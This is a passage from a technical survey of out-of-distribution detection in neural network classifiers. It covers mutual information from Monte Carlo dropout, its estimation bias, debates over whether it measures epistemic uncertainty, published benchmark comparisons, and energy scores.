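The exact MI of a dropout network is an average over every possible mask, and a detector estimates it from $T$ passes. The estimate can't exceed $\ln T$, because it equals the mutual information between the label and the pass number, which is drawn uniformly from 1 to $T$ and so has an entropy of $\ln T$. One pass always gives zero, two give at most 0.693, and ten give at most 2.303. MI also can't exceed $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, so ten passes are enough to reach the maximum on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes, the maximum is 6.91, three times the limit for ten passes.

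The estimate is also too low on average. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of the mean prediction over a few passes is, on average, lower than the entropy of the mean over all masks. The estimate of expected entropy is unbiased because it is a plain average over randomly drawn passes, so it doesn't offset this error.

Suppose half of all dropout masks give logits of (6, 0) and the other half give (0, 6), so the exact MI is 0.676. With two passes, the predictions match half the time and the estimate is then zero, so the average estimate is 0.338. The average rises to 0.623 with 10 passes and 0.671 with 100.

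Unlike a constant bias, this bias can affect AUROC, because it differs between inputs and is zero where the passes never vary. The estimate also has random error. With two passes, half of the inputs in the example score exactly zero, so they tie with familiar inputs on which every pass agrees. The AUROC against these familiar inputs would be 75%, although the exact MI separates the two groups perfectly. With ten passes, only one input in 512 would still score zero. A threshold chosen with one number of passes may also be wrong for another.

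Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members, and that such small samples particularly affect the epistemic estimate. Extra dropout passes take much less computation than extra networks, but they reduce only the sampling error.

### Ambiguous digits and the case for mutual information

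The main argument for using MI instead of predictive entropy is that in-distribution inputs can be ambiguous. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* that predictive entropy is unsuitable for OOD detection because it flags ambiguous in-distribution inputs as OOD. To show this, they introduced Dirty-MNIST, a version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST with many ambiguous digits added.

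The supplement to the published version of a related paper, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), describes how the researchers made the ambiguous digits. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, to blend the codes of two MNIST digits and turn the result into an image. They then drew several labels for each image from the class probabilities given by an ensemble of digit classifiers, so a blend of a 4 and a 9 may have both labels in the training data. Dirty-MNIST combines 60,000 of these training images and 10,000 test images with equal numbers from ordinary MNIST, for totals of 120,000 and 20,000. The OOD set is Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing.

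*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of that paper, plots the entropy of single networks on these images. Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, as it should. But its values for clothing covered the same range as those for digits, so no threshold could separate the two datasets.

Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the case for MI with a deep ensemble of five networks on a problem with one input variable. Every network had high entropy where the training labels were ambiguous. Where there was no training data, some had high entropy and others were confident. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high in both regions, but its MI was high only in the region without data.

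This result may not hold for dropout. The region without data lay between training points, and the spread of dropout predictions often fails to widen in such gaps, so a dropout network's MI might have stayed low there.

The weakness of entropy is hard to see on standard benchmarks because they contain few ambiguous images. Suppose, using the values in the table of examples, that every OOD input produces passes of (6, 0) and (0, 6) and every ID input produces two passes of (6, 0). Predictive entropy and MI both reach an AUROC of 100%. If half of the ID inputs are instead ambiguous and produce 50/50 predictions in both passes, MI still reaches 100%, but the AUROC of predictive entropy falls to 75% because the ambiguous inputs have the same predictive entropy as the OOD inputs.

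*A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) notes that the most popular in-distribution datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, are carefully curated and reliably labelled, but in practice even careful experts find some images hard to label. A detector that works well on CIFAR-10 may therefore flag many legitimate inputs in a hospital or a car, where ambiguous cases are common.

Results for five-member deep ensembles show how little the choice matters on curated data. With a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues measured these AUROCs:

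| OOD set | Ensemble predictive entropy | Ensemble MI |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.1% | 90.9% |

The supplement reports larger differences, in both directions, for ensembles trained on CIFAR-100. With ResNet-50 networks and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, MI had an AUROC of 81.6% and entropy 77.7%. With VGG-16 networks and SVHN, MI had 72.1% and entropy 79.6%. A shortage of ambiguous images can explain why entropy does as well as MI, but not why it scores 7.5 points higher with VGG-16. In that case, the expected entropy that MI subtracts must have carried some of the OOD signal.

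Dirty-MNIST may favour MI somewhat. Its makers used an ensemble's MI to remove "junk" images from the ambiguous set, presumably those with high values. If so, the remaining digits are ones for which different networks tend to give similarly uncertain predictions. The makers discarded that ensemble and trained new networks for their experiments, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The training data also included the ambiguous digits with their several labels, so the networks could learn to split probability between classes in every pass. Given a blend of a 4 and a 9, a classifier trained only on clean digits may predict a confident 4 under some dropout masks and a confident 9 under others, in which case MI will flag the image much as entropy does. The evidence for MI's advantage is therefore strongest when the training data include ambiguous cases with labels that reflect the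 ambiguity.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the same Dirty-MNIST training setup, with the same expectation that ambiguous digits should have high aleatoric uncertainty and clothing high epistemic uncertainty. Researchers in the wider field differ on whether to use aleatoric uncertainty as an OOD signal. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021) lists some work that explicitly rejects it and other work that implicitly includes it by using predictive entropy.

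### Whether MI measures ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the decomposition but doubt that its parts measure what people take them to measure. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and show that MI lacks several of them.

Wimmer and colleagues' main example has two classes and an unknown probability that the label is positive. If the learner considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible, it appears to know nothing, so epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. But the MI is only 0.28 bits (0.19 nats), and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric uncertainty. MI reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this learner does know something, because it has ruled out every value in between. They conclude that MI measures conflict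 between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

They also expect epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when all the plausible probabilities shift by the same amount, but MI can change. Two passes that give a class probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have an MI of 0.020 nats, while passes that give 0.8 and 1.0 have an MI of 0.075. Both pairs differ by 0.2, but the same difference produces a higher MI near certainty. A detector based on MI will therefore rank the input with passes at 0.8 and 1.0 as more out-of-distribution, although its average prediction is more confident.

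The true aleatoric uncertainty of an input is the entropy of its correct label probabilities. Expected entropy can be higher or lower than this because it averages the entropies of models that may all be wrong. When epistemic uncertainty is high, it affects expected entropy too, so subtracting expected entropy from predictive entropy can't cleanly isolate the epistemic part.

Wimmer and colleagues tested these concerns with deep ensembles of ten networks and with ten samples from a Laplace approximation, but not with dropout. They trained the models on 1% to 100% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images. Expected entropy fell as the training set grew in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, even though more training data can't make the test images less ambiguous.

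In another experiment, the classifiers learned to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and were then tested on irregular polygons, which belong to neither class. Total uncertainty rose for both methods. With the Laplace approximation, nearly all the increase was in MI. With the deep ensemble, expected entropy also rose, so a detector that used only MI would miss part of the increase. A rise in expected entropy on out-of-distribution inputs helps detect them, even if it is wrong to call that rise aleatoric.

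A detector only has to rank foreign inputs above familiar ones, so the objection about ignorance does not prove that MI is a bad detector. But MI depends on the form the disagreement takes. It will be high if a foreign input makes the passes split between two confident answers, but only 0.19 nats if the passes spread evenly over all probabilities, and a familiar input can easily match that value. Dropout training doesn't determine which pattern a foreign input produces.

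### The averaged prediction as a reference

A different objection concerns the mean $\bar p$ in the KL formula. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argue that epistemic uncertainty should measure how far a model's prediction may be from the true model's. MI measures how far it is from the average prediction, which need not match any plausible model. With passes of (6, 0) and (0, 6), the average is 50/50, which is far from both predictions and is wrong if either of them is right.

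Their alternative compares every pass with every other pass:

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, p_t)$$

This expected pairwise KL divergence equals MI plus the reverse mutual information, which averages $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_t)$ over the passes, so it is never smaller than MI. For two passes with logits (6, 0) and (0, 6), MI is 0.676, the reverse term is 2.309 and the pairwise measure is 2.985. Doubling the logits to (12, 0) and (0, 12) raises MI only to 0.693, its limit for two classes, but raises the pairwise measure to 6.0. The pairwise measure has no upper limit and becomes infinite if one pass gives zero probability to a class that another pass gives positive probability.

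Schweighofer and colleagues also disagree with Wimmer and colleagues about where epistemic uncertainty should peak. They describe a machine with a button that always lights the same lamp, either red or green, but nobody knows which. Before the first press, the probability of green is either 0 or 1, and a single press would remove all the uncertainty. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be highest before that press, because it should depend on how much the possible predictions differ, not on how many possible models there are. MI is also at its maximum then, so this argument supports MI. Their remaining objection is that quite different sets of predictions can have the same MI, because MI depends only on the average prediction and the expected entropy. The pairwise measure can distinguish such sets.

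The two groups are partly answering different questions. Wimmer and colleagues want to measure how little the learner knows about the correct probabilities, while Schweighofer and colleagues want to measure how wrong a prediction from one plausible model might be. Neither quantity is the probability that an input is out-of-distribution, so experiments are needed to determine which is more useful for detection.

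Schweighofer and colleagues ran such an experiment on ImageNet. The OOD set was ImageNet-O, which contains images from other classes that its makers selected because a standard classifier labelled them confidently. For MC dropout, they applied dropout only at the last layer of an EfficientNet classifier and used 2,000 passes. They also tested an ensemble of ten last layers and an ensemble of ten full networks with different architectures. These were the AUROCs:

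| Method | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | MI | Pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, last layer | 63.1% | 62.9% | 68.2% | 72.0% |
| Ensemble of last layers | 60.0% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| Ensemble of full networks | 70.3% | 69.6% | 71.7% | 71.8% |

With dropout, MI beat predictive entropy by five points, and the pairwise measure beat MI by nearly four more. Measuring disagreement therefore helped, but an AUROC of 72.0% is still well short of reliable detection. ImageNet-O also puts entropy at a disadvantage, because its images were selected for confident predictions, which have low entropy. Dropout disagreement may have a smaller advantage on OOD images that weren't selected this way.

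The order was reversed for finding mistakes on ordinary ImageNet images. With dropout, predictive entropy separated misclassified images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 79.1% for MI. This is consistent with the formula, because many mistakes occur on ambiguous images and MI subtracts the ambiguity.

### Later tests against entropy

A broader test by the same group, in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), was less favourable to MI. They derived nine measures of total uncertainty, which differ in which model makes the prediction and what replaces the true model. Each measure has an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and MI and the pairwise measure are two of the epistemic parts. They computed all of them for deep ensembles of ten networks on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, built from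 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN.

Predictive entropy and the total uncertainty that includes the pairwise measure had the highest average AUROCs. An epistemic measure came first on only one of the 16 pairs, with Tiny ImageNet as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set. The researchers suggest that these datasets may contain little noise, and Kirsch and colleagues explain entropy's good results on curated data the same way. If this explanation is right, the finding would apply only to such data. The experiment didn't test dropout or datasets with many ambiguous images.

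When the same researchers applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 test images, epistemic measures distinguished corrupted from clean images better than entropy did at intermediate severities, and about equally well at the highest. However, most out-of-distribution benchmarks count such corrupted images as in-distribution.

They also tested active learning, the task for which Houlsby and colleagues had introduced MI. On MNIST, ensembles of five small networks learned equally well whether they selected examples by MI or by predictive entropy, and the pairwise measure was among the worst selection methods. On Fashion-MNIST, predictive entropy and expected entropy both beat MI. The pairwise measure gave the best dropout result on ImageNet-O but did poorly here, so its theoretical advantages over MI do not carry over to every task.

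The 2025 study *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* found that MI performed best of three epistemic measures on CIFAR-10. This does not contradict the results above. The study compared epistemic measures with one another, so predictive entropy could still outperform MI.

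## How well dropout disagreement detects out-of-distribution inputs

Many results published as "MC dropout" use predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the class probabilities after averaging over passes. It can be high even when every pass gives the same uncertain prediction, so it does not isolate disagreement. Other results use mutual information (MI) or the variance of the class probabilities across passes, which do measure disagreement. How well predictive entropy detects out-of-distribution inputs is therefore only weak evidence of how well MI does.

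Variance is closer to MI. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, use the approximation

$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

where the variance is taken across passes. In the earlier two-class example, passes at 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as passes at 0.8 and 1.0. The approximation still gives the second pair a higher MI (0.056 against 0.020), because the other class has an average probability of only 0.1 there and dividing by it magnifies the variance. Variance and MI can therefore rank inputs differently when the passes disagree about an improbable class.

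### Adversarial images and blind spots

Early evidence for MI came from adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that a network confidently gives the wrong class. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, hypothesized that such images lie away from natural images, in regions where the network has to extrapolate. If so, a score that detects them should also rise on other inputs unlike the training data.

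They first compared two ways of blending MNIST digits. Blending an autoencoder's codes, a method later used to make Dirty-MNIST, produces a plausible but ambiguous digit, while blending the pixels produces two overlaid digits, which no one would write. A dropout network had high predictive entropy on both kinds, but its MI stayed roughly constant across the autoencoder blends and had a clear peak in the middle of the pixel blends. The network had trained on ordinary MNIST, so MI can stay low on ambiguous digits even without extra ambiguous examples in the training data.

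Toure and Stephens provide some more recent support for this. They trained dropout networks on Fashion-MNIST after replacing 10% to 50% of the labels at random. The relative change in MI averaged about a tenth of the relative change in expected entropy, so the added noise had little effect on MI.

Smith and Gal then tested photographs of cats and dogs, using a ResNet trained on ImageNet with its last layer replaced by dropout and a new layer. They used 20 passes. They attacked the network with three methods at two strengths each, and mixed the adversarial images with ordinary and noisy test images. MI separated the adversarial images from the others with AUROCs between 52.9% and 72.8%. Predictive entropy from the same passes had AUROCs between 4.8% and 48.0%.

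An AUROC far below 50% means that the score is usually higher for normal inputs than for the inputs it should flag. The attacks raise the probability of a wrong class, which lowers the entropy, while many genuine photographs were ambiguous to the network. For the attack on which MI did best, a detector that flagged unusually *low* entropy would have had an AUROC of about 93%, compared with 72.8% for MI. But that detector works only if the operator knows that the unusual inputs are attacks, because it would miss any OOD input on which the network is undecided. MI doesn't need to be reversed in this way, but it did no better than chance against the weakest attack, with an AUROC of 49.7% at one strength and 49.1% at the other among the images whose label the attack changed.

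Smith and Gal also mapped where the MNIST network was uncertain. They compressed the digits to two dimensions, turned points from across the plane back into images and calculated the scores for each image. MI was low near the training digits, as it should be, but it was also low in some regions far from them. In some of these regions, the passes agreed confidently on images that were essentially nonsense, including one that the network labelled as a 2. In other large regions, the passes gave similarly uncertain predictions, so MI missed the images even though predictive entropy was high.

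Pooling several dropout networks trained from different initializations removed some of the holes. Smith and Gal suggest that this is because each network covers only one of the solutions that fit the data. Djupskås and colleagues later found support for this explanation by pooling networks in tests on simple curves.

### Dropout against the same network without it

A classifier provides a softmax confidence and an entropy from one ordinary run, so dropout has to improve on those to justify its extra passes. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) is useful for this comparison because it lists MI separately from another score, labelled only "MC-dropout". The experiments used VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with every dropout layer active and 100 passes. The table shows part of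 the results. FPR95 treats ID as the positive class, so it is the share of OOD images accepted as ID.

| Training set, OOD set | Softmax AUROC | "MC-dropout" AUROC | MI AUROC | Softmax FPR95 | MI FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 87.6% | 87.2% | 90.1% | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 90.2% | 91.9% | 95.4% | 27.4% | 23.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 89.1% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
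| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 86.8% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 74.0% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 73.7% | 86.3% | 93.2% | 61.7% | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 71.9% | 87.5% | 94.7% | 65.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise | 12.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 94.9% | 0.0% |

These are among the best results for dropout MI. MI had a higher AUROC than both other scores in every row, and the improvement over softmax confidence was large for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network was usually more confident on Gaussian noise than on real test images, so softmax confidence ranked the two backwards. But the dropout passes disagreed enough on the noise for MI to separate it from the test images almost perfectly.

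The results are weakest for Tiny ImageNet, the nearest of these OOD sets to CIFAR. For the CIFAR-10 network, MI from 100 passes improved the AUROC by 2.5 points over a single softmax output but worsened FPR95 from 35.5% to 40.0%.

MI also did worse than softmax confidence on MNIST. With Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set, MI had an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 98.1% for softmax confidence and 98.3% for the entropy of an ordinary run. With uniform noise, MI had 95.2% and softmax confidence had 98.1%. A small network trained on clean digits leaves little room for improvement. Abdelzad and colleagues could not test MI on their ResNets because those networks had no dropout layers.

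In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined how the benefit of dropout depends on the difficulty of the OOD inputs. They took ImageNet-21k classes that are not among the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed any that overlapped with one of those 1,000. For each network and score, they ranked the remaining classes by average confidence on 150 images per class. They then formed groups of 1,000 classes at eleven levels of difficulty and tested the detector on 50 other images per class. At the hardest level, softmax confidence performed close to chance.

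For dropout, Galil and colleagues used the predictive entropy of 30 passes, not mutual information. It improved on softmax confidence, mostly at the easier levels, and the improvement shrank as the classes got harder. But this comparison changes both the number of runs and the score, from the largest probability to entropy. When they compared dropout with the entropy of a single ordinary run, the gain was only slight at most levels. Most of the apparent benefit of dropout therefore came from using entropy, which takes almost no extra computation. Dropout did help or harm a few networks considerably.

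Galil and colleagues rebuilt the groups for every score, so each score was tested on the classes that were hardest for it. This avoids favouring one score with a test designed around another, but it also means the scores were not compared on identical images. The choice of network seems to have mattered more than the choice of score. One vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave the best detection with every score they tried, including dropout.

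Viceroy butterflies, a hard class, illustrate why more passes may not help. They look very much like monarch butterflies, one of the thousand training classes, and every network in the study labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. If a viceroy has all the features that identify a monarch, predictions are unlikely to differ between dropout masks.

Dropout did considerably worse than softmax confidence in a recent test on human movement. Khanal and Zhou (2026), in *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, trained a transformer on NTU-120, a dataset of 120 actions recorded as three-dimensional skeletons. Their OOD set contained 29,005 exercise sequences extracted from ordinary gym videos. The predictive entropy of 20 dropout passes had an AUROC of 81.1%, compared with 94.3% for softmax confidence and 98.1% for the disagreement of a deep ensemble of three networks.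 On a second OOD set of general videos, UCF101, the AUROC of dropout entropy was 82.7%.

The gym videos gave only two-dimensional positions, so Khanal and Zhou filled the missing depth coordinate with zeros. A simple check for zero depth should separate the two datasets perfectly, so 81.1% looks poor. The dropout score was entropy, so the result does not test dropout disagreement. The ensemble score used a different source of predictions and also summarised them differently, so the 17-point gap can't be attributed entirely to training separate networks.

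Adding dropout to a detector that already works may not improve OOD detection much. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) classified galaxies by shape with a ResNet-34. They credit their large improvement in OOD detection to a loss based on distances between features, not to dropout. That loss also reduced the original network's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.0095 to 0.0026. With dropout added, the error was slightly higher, at 0.0033.

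### Medical tests and the ranking of errors

Papers often report how well a score identifies the classifier's mistakes, which is a separate task from OOD detection. MI can do well at one and poorly at the other, as Schweighofer and colleagues' ImageNet results showed.

Toure and Stephens used this kind of test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They pooled 39,970 retinal photographs and sorted them into four grades, two of which require treatment. The system refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor and keeps the rest. Toure and Stephens counted how many patients among the kept cases needed treatment but were classified as safe, and summarised the results over all referral rates as an area, where smaller is better.

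With a dropout rate of 0.3 and 30 passes, MI had an area of 0.425. Another score computed from the same passes did better, with an area of 0.197. This score rises when probability shifts between a safe grade and one that needs treatment from pass to pass, while MI treats all grades alike. The passes therefore contained useful information about dangerous errors that MI did not use.

Results from other Bayesian methods don't carry over to dropout here. When Toure and Stephens used a low-rank Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights, MI had an area of 0.436 and predictive entropy 0.604. The order of the scores changed markedly when they switched to dropout, and the score that had done best, at 0.285, rose to 0.419. They attribute this to the regions of false confidence that Smith and Gal had described.

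Their OOD tests of MI also used low-rank Bayesian networks instead of dropout. In the first test, with a network trained on images of clothing, MI distinguished those images from handwritten Japanese characters with an AUROC of 72.4%, compared with 66.5% for softmax confidence. The second test used a network trained to predict death from intensive-care patients' records, with newborns' records as the OOD inputs. MI had an AUROC of 80.2%, compared with 68.8% for softmax confidence. These results favour MI as a summary of uncertainty, but they do not show that MI computed from dropout passes would have the same advantage.

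Khanal and Zhou also measured errors, and concluded that dropout fails almost completely under such a shift. When the system kept the half of the gym sequences on which dropout was most certain, 99.4% of its predictions were wrong. But the classifier was right on only 1.6% of all the gym sequences, so even a score that ranked every correct prediction first would leave an error rate of 96.8% in that half. The result mainly reflects the classifier's accuracy and gives little information about whether dropout can rank errors.

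### Dropout rate, placement and number of passes

The tests above differ in dropout rate, placement and number of passes, so comparing their AUROCs can't isolate the effect of any one setting. In the last-layer formula, changing the dropout rate while keeping the weights fixed doesn't change the order of the variances. It can change the order of the MI values, because the softmax flattens large gaps between logits.

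Take two inputs to a two-class classifier. For one input, a single feature contributes 6 to the gap in favour of the first class. For the other, two features contribute 2 and −2. The variance of the gap is 4.5 times larger for the first input at any dropout rate, but the order of MI depends on the rate:

| Dropout rate | MI, one feature contributing 6 | MI, features contributing 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
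| 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.302 |

At a dropout rate of 0.1, the two opposing features usually both survive and cancel out, so most passes give the same 50/50 prediction. At 0.5, half of the masks keep only one of them, and those passes support opposite classes depending on which feature remains. Changing the dropout rate can therefore change how a detector ranks two inputs, even if the weights stay the same. Retraining the network at the new rate would also change the weights, which may reduce or increase the effect. In either case, a threshold chosen at one rate should not be reused at another.

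The dropout rate also affects how many passes the detector needs. In the first input above, disagreement appears only when a mask removes the one important feature. At a rate of 0.1, there is a 59% chance that all five passes keep that feature, which makes the estimated MI exactly zero. The chance falls to 12% with 20 passes, 4% with 30 and almost zero with 100. At a rate of 0.5, five passes all agree only 6% of the time. A low dropout rate damages the network's predictions less, but it makes the masks that reveal disagreement rarer.

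Khanal and Zhou varied the number of passes from 5 to 30 and found no improvement in accuracy or in the error rate of the predictions they kept. They concluded that the failure was structural. But almost all predictions on the gym data were wrong at any setting, so these two measures could hardly have improved. More passes might have affected AUROC differently.

The placement of dropout determines which parts of the network can vary between passes. Smith and Gal applied dropout only before the new last layer, as Schweighofer and colleagues did on ImageNet, so every pass used the same features. Abdelzad and colleagues kept dropout active in every layer that contained it, so the features could also differ between passes. Using dropout in more layers may explain their higher AUROCs, but their tasks were also different and, for noise and house numbers, probably easier.

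Toure and Stephens found a related problem when they froze a trained network and made only its last layer Bayesian. They again added random labels to CIFAR-10. With a low-rank Bayesian network trained end to end, the relative change in MI was at most 4% of the change in expected entropy. With frozen features, it was between 74% and 183%. MI then responded to label noise much as entropy does, which removes the main reason for preferring MI. These figures are not for dropout, but they report that none of the three methods they tried, including dropout, made up for the frozen features.

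Dropout can also make the classifier less accurate. In the cat-and-dog experiment, the average of the passes was less accurate than the ordinary network, possibly because the high dropout rate removed features the classifier needed. A system can avoid this loss by taking the label from a run without dropout and using the dropout passes only for the OOD score.

### What reliable detection would require

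No single AUROC makes a detector reliable, because the acceptable number of errors depends on the application. A fair test should at least include new classes that resemble the training classes, since a detector can be near-perfect on noise but much weaker on photographs, as the CIFAR results show. The test should also compare MI with the entropy of one ordinary run of the same network, because much of the benefit credited to dropout can come from the choice of summary.

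The advantage may also depend on the network and training procedure. Abdelzad and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.7% for dropout MI with VGG-16, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and only 73.3% for the entropy of the ordinary network. With the same architecture and datasets, Mukhoti and colleagues found that entropy did better than MI for deep ensembles, with MI reaching only 72.1%. These results do not contradict each other, because ensembles are a different method and the networks may have been trained differently. But the two MI values differ by more than 20 points, so neither can be assumed for a new system without testing it.

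Finally, the threshold has to keep the number of alarms manageable at the actual rate of foreign inputs. Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier with dropout receives 10,000 images, of which 100 resemble Tiny ImageNet and the rest are familiar. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images flags 495 of them. With the FPR95 of 58.4% measured for MI, it also flags about 42 of the foreign images. Someone would have to check about 537 images to find those 42, and the classifier would still assign the other 58 to its known classes.

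## Energy scores, read from a classifier or trained

Mutual information needs many passes and depends only on the class probabilities. The energy score needs a single pass and is computed from the logits themselves. Liu and colleagues define it as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

A higher energy means the input is more likely OOD. For the cat, dog and truck logits of 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials sum to 63.0, so the energy is $-\log 63.0 = -4.14$. The largest exponential usually makes up most of the sum, so the energy is close to minus the largest logit. With ten classes, it is at most $\log 10 = 2.30$ below that value.

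The original formula has a temperature that divides the logits. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher temperatures made detection worse, so the temperature can stay at 1 and needs no tuning. A detector with dropout could average the energy over several passes, but the basic score uses one ordinary pass.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

The argument for energy over softmax confidence starts from an identity. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives

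$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + f_{\max}(x)$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit. In the example, −4.14 + 4 = −0.14, which is the logarithm of 0.87. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and foreign inputs.

The identity also explains why the CIFAR-10 picture and the house number in the opening section had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Their top logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1. Softmax confidence doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how far the top logit exceeds the others.

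But both scores put the two pictures in the right order, and energy has an advantage only where the two scores rank inputs differently. In the earlier ten-class example, where the top logit led the others by 7, confidence was the same whether the top logit was 12 or 2, but the energies were −12.01 and −2.01.

Liu and colleagues tested the two scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six OOD sets of scenes, textures and house numbers. Energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. All FPR95 figures in this section take ID as the positive class. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and energy had the lower AUROC on textures and house numbers. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%. These 2020 results made energy a standard baseline. However, all six sets count as far OOD for CIFAR, so the results give little evidence about new classes that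 resemble the training classes.

### Whether energy tracks input density

Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, while softmax confidence is not. Any energy function defines a density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the integral of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs, which makes the density integrate to 1. It is the same for every input, so lower energy always means higher $p(x)$. Later work repeated the claim; *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), for example, calls the energy score "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

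The algebra is correct, but $p(x)$ is the density that the logits define. It need not resemble the density of the training data. Suppose that some function $c(x)$ is added to every logit:

$$f'_k(x) = f_k(x) + c(x), \qquad E'(x) = E(x) - c(x)$$

Adding the same term $c(x)$ to every logit changes the energy by $-c(x)$. The class probabilities and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, because the softmax divides out the common factor $e^{c(x)}$. Since $c$ can be any function of the input, a classifier with a given loss could have any energy function. Minimising the loss therefore can't force the energy to follow the input density.

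Elflein (2021) makes the same point in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* about a type of network that uses the sum of the exponentiated logits as a measure of certainty. Multiplying that sum by any factor leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so its value has no meaning after cross-entropy training. The energy is the negative logarithm of the same sum.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example in which the energy and the density disagree. Li was also a co-author of the original energy paper. Their data come from Gaussian distributions, one for each class. In the simplest case there is one input variable, and the two classes have means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1. The ideal classifier can use either of these logits:

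$$f_k(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu_k)^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad f'_k(x) = \mu_k x - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^2$$

They differ by $x^2/2$ for both classes, so they give the same probabilities. The energies are quite different:

| $x$ | Density, relative to $x = 2$ | Probability of first class | Energy from $f$ | Energy from $f'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
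| 6 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 8.00 | −10.00 |

Data are extremely rare at 6, and the first logits give that point the highest energy of the three. The second logits give it the lowest, so a detector using them would treat it as the most familiar. An ordinary linear layer produces logits of the second form.

To make the energy follow the density, Morteza and Li model the network's features as one Gaussian per class and replace the logits with squared distances from the class means. Under their model, this energy follows the density of the features, though not of the pixels. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 73.60% with ordinary energy to 57.03%, but on CIFAR-10 it rose from 33.01% to 37.21%. An older score that uses only the distance to the nearest class mean had 57.01% on CIFAR-100, so the improvement seems to have come from the distances and not from the energy formula.

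Density might be a poor way to detect OOD inputs, even when it is estimated accurately. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that ranking inputs by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID data from uniform noise. There is no good reason to expect a classifier that tells animal photographs from random pixels to recognise a photograph of a bottle as OOD. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that generative models, which estimate density directly, can assign a high likelihood to OOD images.

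### Why energy can work without the density claim

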